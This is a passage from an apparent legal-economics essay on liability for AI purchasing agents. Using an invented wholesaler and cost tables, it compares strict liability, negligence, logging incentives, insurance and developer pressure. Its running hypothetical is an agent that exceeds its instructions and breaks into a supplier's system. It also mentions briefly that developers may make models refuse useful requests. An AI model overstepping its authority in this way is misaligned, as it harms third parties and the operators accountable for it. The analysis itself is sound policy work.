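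The wholesaler should then trace what the agent did and repair it by cancelling mistaken orders, correcting altered records and helping the supplier restore anything the agent damaged. Copied data is harder to deal with, because the agent may have used it to produce something else. Everalbum, a photo app company, for example, had trained a face-recognition system on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the models built with that data and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Similarly, if the wholesaler deleted the supplier's price list but left the notes about it that the agent stores between tasks, the agent could go on using the prices after a restart.

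Firms may worry that a quick repair will look like an admission of fault. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent. In the contempt cases, however, judges treated rapid improvement as evidence that a party could have acted sooner. Even so, an operator under a court order risks more by continuing the violation than by revealing that it could have stopped earlier.

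Perez found no AI law that settles who may approve a return to service, or on what evidence. The wholesaler should not leave that decision to the employee who is waiting for stock. It could require an explanation of how the agent got in, a fix, and a repeat of the test that the agent would have failed before the fix, then restart the agent with one supplier. Sometimes nobody will find the explanation because it lies inside the model. Restarting the agent would then be reasonable only with less access, so that the same choice by the model could no longer cause the same harm.

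## How each standard changes what operators spend on control

Most firms will pay for access limits, logs and a tested way to stop the agent only if they expect to save more than they spend. The liability rule affects that calculation by determining how much of the supplier's loss the wholesaler must count as its own cost.

### The wholesaler's cheapest choice

The standard economic model comes from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A firm chooses the level of care that keeps its own costs lowest, counting both what it spends on precautions and the damages it expects to pay. The law should make that the same level at which precautions and accidents together cost least. If x is the level of care, c(x) is what it costs and l(x) is the expected loss from accidents, the best x is the one that minimises:

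c(x) + l(x)

For example, a 5% yearly risk of a $2 million break-in counts as an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The wholesaler's figures in this section are invented, and the risks are far higher than in the earlier Hand formula example so that the differences are easier to see. Suppose the wholesaler has three options.

| Controls | Yearly cost | Yearly risk of a break-in | Expected loss | Total cost |
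|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Basic | $20,000 | 2% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Full | $50,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $70,000 |

Basic controls are best. Full controls would cost another $30,000 and prevent only another $20,000 of losses.

Under strict liability, the wholesaler pays for every break-in, so its own cost equals the total cost and it buys basic controls. Now suppose that under negligence the court treats basic controls as reasonable care. A wholesaler without them can expect to pay $100,000 a year in damages, while one with them pays only the $20,000 they cost, so the wholesaler buys them under this rule too.

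The wholesaler bears the remaining $40,000 under strict liability, and the supplier bears it under negligence, but on these assumptions both rules lead to the same precautions. This counts against the worry in IMDA's group that strict liability discourages firms from investing in safeguards, and equally against the expectation that it makes them more careful.

Negligence works this well only if the court chooses the right level of care, which a court applying strict liability does not have to do. If the court required full controls, the wholesaler would buy them for $50,000, because basic controls plus damages would cost it $60,000. Total costs would then be $10,000 higher than necessary. If the court required controls that cost $70,000, the wholesaler would find it cheaper to buy basic controls and pay for the accidents, much as it would under strict liability.

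Presumed fault leads to the same spending as negligence if a careful wholesaler can always prove its care.

Shavell assumed that firms can pay whatever they owe, that they don't mind risk as such, and that the legal system costs nothing to run. For simplicity, he also assumed that courts can easily tell whether someone took enough care. Once any of these assumptions fails, the standards lead operators to spend different amounts on control.

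### Excuses that cost nothing

If a court accepts a written instruction as a reasonable effort, the wholesaler can give one for free and owe nothing whatever happens. Basic controls would cost it $20,000 and save it nothing, so it doesn't buy them. In this example, the instruction leaves the risk at 5%, so the supplier faces an expected loss of $100,000 a year, the same as if operators had no liability.

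The wholesaler may rely on an instruction because it sincerely thinks the instruction works. If its competitors also rely on instructions, a firm that pays for controls has to charge more for its goods.

Excusing inability can have a worse effect, because it gives the wholesaler a reason to avoid a precaution it could easily afford. In the earlier example of a supplier's phone call, a working stop cut the loss from $2 million to $375,000. Suppose the wholesaler has basic controls, is liable only for damage that continues after the call, and could maintain a tested stop for $8,000 a year. If the yearly risk is 2%, the stop prevents $32,500 of expected loss a year, far more than it costs.

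If the wholesaler can avoid liability by pleading that it was unable to stop the agent, it saves $8,000 by having no way to stop it. Having one could even leave the wholesaler worse off, since it might have to pay if its staff were slow to use it.

The rule on self-induced inability reverses this. A wholesaler that never arranged a stop would be liable for the extra $1,625,000, an expected cost of $32,500 a year, so it would spend the $8,000. A firm saves the same amount by having no stop whether it planned its inability, as the couple in *FTC v. Affordable Media* apparently did, or simply never arranged one. This is a good economic reason to apply the rule to careless firms as well, a question the contempt cases leave unsettled.

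The rule has to work through compensation, though, because a daily fine cannot make a firm use a stop mechanism that doesn't exist. If the mechanism cost $40,000 a year, the wholesaler would be right not to buy it, and a court applying negligence should find that decision reasonable.

### When the operator cannot pay

A firm cannot pay more in damages than its assets are worth. If the wholesaler has only $500,000 in assets, a $2 million judgment costs it the same as a $500,000 one, and the supplier bears the rest of the loss.

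Under strict liability, the wholesaler now pays an average of 5% of $500,000, or $25,000 a year, if it has no controls. With basic controls, it pays $20,000 plus 2% of $500,000, or $30,000 a year. It therefore buys no controls, although basic controls would still reduce the total cost by $40,000.

Negligence gives a better result than strict liability. Having no controls still costs the wholesaler $25,000, but basic controls cost it only $20,000 because they remove its liability completely. Under strict liability, basic controls only reduce the chance that the wholesaler loses everything.

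This advantage has limits. On these figures, strict liability gives the wholesaler a financial reason to buy basic controls only if it has at least about $667,000 in assets, and negligence does so only if it has at least $400,000.

Ramakrishnan uses the same argument against strict liability for AI developers, and thinks it still applies when the developer has to prove that it took care. The wholesaler's figures support him. If a careful wholesaler with $500,000 had a 20% chance of failing to prove that, basic controls would cost it $22,000, still less than the $25,000 cost of having no controls.

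Ramakrishnan's own example is less convincing. In it, a developer with $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion disaster. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. The most expensive option is clearly best for society. He says a negligence standard gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the two more expensive options.

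If the $50 million option counts as reasonable care, the developer prefers it to the $10 million option, which would cost $60 million once expected liability is included. But the threat of damages cannot make the $200 million option worthwhile. A developer that chose the $10 million option would face only $50 million in expected liability, and it would not spend another $190 million to avoid that. When the possible harm is 40 times what a firm owns, a negligence standard helps somewhat, but the firm will still spend too little on control.

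Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's lawyer can tell its leaders that following best practice offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer cannot say that, and businesspeople and programmers may have more influence over what the company decides.

Strict liability also gives a rich firm a reason to run its agent through a poorer subsidiary. A large wholesaler could cut its expected costs from $60,000 to $25,000 by using a subsidiary that owned only $500,000. Under negligence, only a much poorer subsidiary would save it money. Evidence from pollution suggests that firms respond to this kind of protection. Akey and Appel (2021) found that toxic emissions from subsidiaries' American factories rose by 5% to 9% after a 1998 Supreme Court decision gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, apparently because the subsidiaries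 invested less in reducing pollution. An agent's risk is harder to measure than a factory's emissions, so operators might find it easier to cut back on control unnoticed.

### Why a firm may prefer not to keep logs

Logs can help a firm prevent harm, but they can also help others prove that the firm caused it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyses this problem for companies whose employees break the law. It distinguishes preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less rewarding, from policing measures such as monitoring and investigation, which make it more likely to be discovered.

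In their example, a firm must decide whether to monitor its staff. Without monitoring, five employees commit a wrong, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each. If the fine for each wrong detected is F, the firm expects to pay F in total. With monitoring, only three employees commit a wrong, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring. It will therefore not monitor, and a higher fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

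The wholesaler could face the same problem. Suppose it already has basic controls and is strictly liable. Detailed logs would cost $5,000 a year. Staff who read them would notice problems sooner, which would reduce the risk of a break-in from 2% to 1.5%. The chance that somebody traces a break-in to the wholesaler would also rise from 40% to 90% because of the logs.

Leaving aside the cost of the basic controls, the logs reduce the total cost from $40,000 to $35,000, so the wholesaler should keep them. But they double its own expected cost, from $16,000 (40% of $40,000) to $32,000 ($5,000 for the logs plus 90% of $30,000 in damages).

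Arlen and Kraakman mention an American securities firm, Princeton Newport, whose records were used in this way. The government first suspected illegal trading because of the firm's own records, and later obtained evidence from its documents and taped telephone calls.

The problem may be harder to solve with agents than with employees. Employees may behave better when they know their firm records their calls, because they fear punishment. An agent has no comparable fear, so logs reduce the risk only if somebody reads them and changes something. A wholesaler that stored its logs unread would take on the extra liability without reducing the risk.

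Several rules could restore the incentive:

- If missing logs meant that the wholesaler always paid, going without them would cost it $40,000, and it would prefer to keep them at $32,000.
- If a court treated logs as part of reasonable care and excused a wholesaler that had them, keeping them would cost $5,000 and going without would cost $16,000.
- If damages rose as the chance of being traced fell, a wholesaler without logs would pay $5 million when caught and one with logs about $2.2 million. Its expected costs would then be $40,000 without logs and $35,000 with them.

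The rule on missing logs is close to presumed fault, and seems the most practical for an ordinary civil claim because nobody pays more than the supplier lost. But it works only if the supplier knows whose agent was responsible, so it doesn't help when the break-in came from an unknown address and there is no one to sue. If the agent used the wholesaler's own account, the supplier can sue the wholesaler, and the missing logs count against it.

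Treating logs as part of reasonable care has a different weakness, which is that it encourages firms to keep logs only if a court has already required them or firms expect one to. If a wholesaler with basic controls meets the standard of care without logs, negligence gives it no reason to spend the $5,000. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts may set a monitoring duty too high or too low, but argue that even a badly defined duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

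Raising damages is difficult in practice because the supplier would receive more than it lost, and a firm with $500,000 cannot pay $5 million. The increase also has to depend on whether the operator keeps logs. If every operator paid $5 million when caught, the wholesaler's expected cost would rise to $72,500 with logs and stay at $40,000 without them. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) shows more generally that dividing the harm by the chance of punishment is often the wrong formula.

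Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed rule, under which a firm that monitors, investigates and reports properly would still pay for the harm, and a firm that did not would pay considerably more. Careful firms would still pay because strict liability is usually better at encouraging preventive measures that outsiders cannot easily judge. For example, if the wholesaler's buyers earn a bonus for fast orders, they may keep widening the agent's access. A judge would probably never examine the bonus scheme, but a wholesaler that pays for every break-in has a reason to do so.

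Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at most partly remove companies' fear of evidence, and might make it worse. Proof that a company knew about a danger can still increase what it pays, because American juries may award punitive damages, extra sums meant to punish. Strict liability also makes evidence of what caused the harm more damaging to the company. He compares a developer that serves its model online, where it can log what users do, with one that releases its model for anybody to download. If an attacker uses the downloaded model, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was. Under negligence, choosing the less traceable release without a good reason could itself count as careless, which gives the developer some reason to avoid it.

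An operator has a similar choice between an online service that keeps records and a downloaded model that leaves none. There may be good reasons to use the downloaded model, such as keeping customer data in the building, but a court should ask what the wholesaler did to replace the missing records.

Negligence cases can also reveal useful information, because the injured party has to find out what the defendant did. Ramakrishnan cites Reynolds (2016), who found evidence that private lawsuits helped start car recalls. Under strict liability, lawyers have less reason to investigate what the defendant did. But a lawsuit over one purchasing agent is unlikely to attract as much attention as one over a dangerous car, and the supplier may settle before learning much.

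### How much to use the agent

Risk depends on how much an operator uses its agent as well as on how much care it takes. Economists call the amount of use the activity level. A wholesaler that doubles the number of orders its agent places may roughly double the number of break-ins, even if it supervises each order as well as before.

Shavell's example is a taxi business. Under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for the pedestrians they still injure, so fares don't include the cost of those injuries. Under strict liability, drivers pay that cost, so fares rise and people take fewer rides.

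The liability standard also affects whether an operator uses an agent at all. With basic controls, the wholesaler's agent costs $60,000 a year, made up of $20,000 for controls and $40,000 in expected losses from break-ins. Suppose it saves $45,000 of staff time compared with ordering by hand. Under negligence, the wholesaler pays only for the controls, so it uses the agent and gains $25,000, while the supplier bears the expected losses. Under strict liability, the wholesaler would pay the full $60,000, so it would go back to ordering by hand. If the agent saved $70,000, the wholesaler would use it under either rule, and would be right to, because the savings would exceed the full cost.

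A court could partly correct this by requiring more care than would otherwise be sensible, as Shavell suggested. If it required full controls, the agent would cost the wholesaler $50,000, so a firm that saved only $45,000 by using it would stop. But a firm that saved $70,000 would keep using it with full controls, wasting $10,000 a year.

Ramakrishnan thinks the difference between the rules is smaller than this suggests, because many decisions can count as either activity or care. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anybody to use. He also cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, in which Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all in a place where they cannot play without creating a substantial risk. A court could reason the same way about an agent plainly unsuited to its job.

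Courts are more likely to question whether an operator should have used an agent than how much it used one. A judge might ask why a wholesaler let an agent log in to suppliers' systems, but is very unlikely to ask why the agent placed 400 orders a week instead of 200. Ramakrishnan concedes that few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer route because it was prettier.

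The supplier also chooses its activity level, which is how many customers can connect to its systems and how much it keeps there. If the wholesaler pays for every break-in, the supplier has less reason to limit either, so long as it takes ordinary precautions. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both parties to the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more. Here the wholesaler's probably does, because the wholesaler can switch the agent off without closing its business, while the supplier cannot easily trade without a computer system.

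The earlier objection, about activities that mostly benefit other people, is more difficult. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, which protect people who never buy them. He thinks liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market, and cites Engstrom's account of how research revived and prices partly stabilised after legislation protected manufacturers.

Shavell (2018) answered in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the government should keep strict liability and subsidise such activities. On that view, agents should not be exempted just because they are becoming common. Ramakrishnan replies that a suitable subsidy is unlikely to exist. Even a generously subsidised developer would have reason to make its model refuse useful requests that might occasionally lead to harm.

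His reply is stronger for a general-purpose model than for the wholesaler's agent. The agent's main benefit is cheaper ordering, which goes to the wholesaler and its customers, and they can pay for the harm through the price of the goods. His reply would be stronger in the case of the charity that uses an agent to find people housing.

### When nobody knows what the court will require

So far we have assumed the wholesaler knows that basic controls are enough. In reality it would have to guess what a judge would think several years later. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper by Calfee and Craswell (1985), presents a model in which this uncertainty can make a firm take either too little care or too much. The usual reference on the effects of such uncertainty is their later paper, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

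They let x stand for how risky the firm's conduct is, L(x) for the expected loss and F(x) for the chance that a court finds the conduct unacceptable. The firm's expected damages are F(x) multiplied by L(x). Whether the firm wants to take more risk than is best for society depends on the sign of this expression at the best level of x:

[1 − F(x)]L′(x) − F′(x)L(x)

The first part is the share of the extra harm from slightly riskier conduct that the firm expects not to pay for, and it pushes the firm towards too little care. The second part is the increase in the chance of being held liable for the whole loss, which pushes the firm towards too much care. The firm takes too much risk if the expression is positive and is too cautious if it is negative.

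The wholesaler may spend too little or too much on control, depending on how strict courts are. Suppose lenient courts would find a firm careless 25% of the time if it had no controls, 15% if it had basic ones and 5% if it had full ones. Having no controls would cost the wholesaler $25,000 and basic controls would cost it $26,000, so it buys none. Now suppose courts are severe, and the chances are 100%, 90% and 10%. Basic controls would cost it $56,000 and full controls $52,000, so it buys full controls even though they are not worth their cost.

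Uncertainty leads to excessive care only if a careless firm pays for the whole loss. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which the firm pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused. Under this rule, uncertainty always pushes firms towards too little care. With severe courts, for example, the wholesaler would owe 90% of the $20,000 that full controls would have prevented. Basic controls would then cost it $38,000 in all, and it would keep them. Ordinary negligence law requires that the carelessness caused the loss, which has a similar effect, at least when someone can show what would have happened with better controls.

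Presumed fault adds uncertainty about whether an operator can prove it had controls. Suppose a wholesaler with basic controls has a 20% chance of failing to prove that it had them, which adds $8,000 to its expected costs. If spending $3,000 on certificates and reports would cut that chance to 5%, the wholesaler will spend the money and save $3,000 overall. None of that spending prevents a break-in, which was the earlier worry about paperwork.

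Firms may accept a stricter standard if it is clear. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large, well-advised companies often ask regulators to clarify vague rules, even when the clear version is less favourable. Their explanation, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), is that uncertainty harms firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. On the figures above, the wholesaler would prefer a definite checklist costing $25,000 to $20,000 of basic controls plus $8,000 in expected liability. This may be why operators want safe harbours, but it does not show that the law should grant them.

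Strict liability avoids most of this uncertainty because the court does not assess the wholesaler's care. The parties could still dispute the cause and size of the loss.

### What insurance can and cannot repair

A 2% chance of losing $2 million would worry a small firm much more than a certain bill for $40,000. Under strict liability, the firm might overspend on controls or give up a useful agent. Insurance replaces the risk with a predictable premium, and can also solve the problem of operators that cannot pay damages.

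Suppose the law requires a wholesaler with $500,000 to carry $2 million of insurance, and ignore the insurer's own expenses. An insurer that can check the wholesaler's controls would charge $100,000 a year without controls and $40,000 with basic ones. Basic controls cost $20,000 a year, so the wholesaler would pay a total of $60,000 with them and $100,000 without. It would buy them, just as a richer firm would, and would use the agent only if doing so saved more than $60,000 a year.

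If the insurer cannot check whether a firm has controls, it has to charge every firm the same premium. The wholesaler then gains nothing by spending $20,000 on controls, so it drops them. The insurer could impose a deductible, but on these figures it would have to exceed about $667,000 to make basic controls worthwhile, and a firm with $500,000 could not pay that.

The important issue is therefore what an insurer can observe. It can probably verify separate supplier accounts, expiring passwords and a recorded test of the stop fairly cheaply. Estimating how often the model ignores instructions would be much harder. An insurer could also refuse to pay if the wholesaler kept no logs, which would work like the rule on missing logs without a court having to adopt it.

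Weil and colleagues note that car insurers advise drivers and offer discounts for safe driving. They think insurers could similarly tie AI premiums to safety standards and certification. They also recommend compulsory cover for some uses. The evidence from cars is mixed, though. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths, as did laws that reduced drivers' liability. Loughran (2001), a RAND study, found that such laws had no significant effect on fatal accidents. Drivers also risk their own lives, so they have a reason to take care that the wholesaler lacks.

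Losses caused by agents can also be harder for insurers to predict. Car accidents are mostly independent of each other, so an insurer can estimate the yearly total quite well, but Weil and colleagues note that many AI applications may depend on the same few models and could fail together. If one faulty update led 500 insured agents to break into suppliers' systems in the same week, and each caused a $2 million loss, the insurer would owe $1 billion. To guard against this, it would have to hold large reserves, buy insurance of its own or exclude such events, and any of these would make the cover more expensive or less useful.

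Some possible disasters are too large for any insurer to cover. Weil and colleagues would allow punitive damages to reflect that uninsurable risk, so a developer could pay extra after a near miss. A $2 million break-in is well below the scale of those disasters.

Under negligence, a careful wholesaler would need little liability insurance, because it would rarely owe anything. The supplier would need insurance against break-ins instead. The supplier's insurer could charge it less for having better defences, but would have no contract with the wholesaler and little influence over how the wholesaler set up its agent.

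### Whether developers feel the pressure

Operators can limit an agent's access, but only the developer can change how the model tends to behave. Strict liability for operators could still influence developers if operators were willing to pay more for safer models.

Suppose a safer model would cut the risk of a break-in from 2% to 1% for a wholesaler with basic controls. Under strict liability, the wholesaler would save $20,000 a year, so it would pay up to that much extra for the model. If its assets were only $500,000, it would save $5,000. Under negligence, if basic controls count as reasonable care, the wholesaler already owes nothing and would save nothing by using the safer model. The $20,000 saving would go to the supplier, which does not choose the model.

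A court could narrow this difference by treating the choice of model as part of reasonable care. In Herbosch's example, a doctor may be negligent for using an outdated agent when a better one was available. This approach would work best when one model was clearly safer for the same job.

The larger obstacle is that operators often cannot tell which model is safer. Shavell illustrated this problem with the example of food poisoning at restaurants. If customers know how safe each restaurant is, they avoid the dangerous ones, and restaurants take care even without liability. But if customers know only the average risk, they won't pay more to eat at a restaurant that spends more on hygiene, so all the restaurants take too little care.

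Operators choosing a model may know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions without knowing which developer's models do so least. Herbosch accepts that well-informed operators would choose better systems and so reward developers for improving them. But he thinks developers often cannot predict their systems' behavior well enough to inform operators properly, and concludes that developers should bear some liability too.

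Customers should find it easier to press vendors for features they can see. The wholesaler can check whether a product offers a separate key for each supplier, a spending limit or downloadable logs, and buy elsewhere if it doesn't. Operators' liability may therefore improve the controls around agents sooner than the models themselves. That would still be useful, because missing limits of this kind contributed to PocketOS's loss.

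Developers would also need to notice the demand. One wholesaler's $20,000 means little to a large AI company, but 10,000 similar customers would be worth $200 million a year. An insurer that covered many of them could compare claims across models and charge customers less for using the safer ones, which would give them a reason to switch without testing the models themselves. The comparison would take time, because break-ins are rare even at the invented rates used here. With 1,000 customers on each model, an insurer would expect about 20 claims a year from the riskier model and 10 from the safer one, and chance alone could produce much of that difference. The developer might replace both models before the insurer was confident which was safer.
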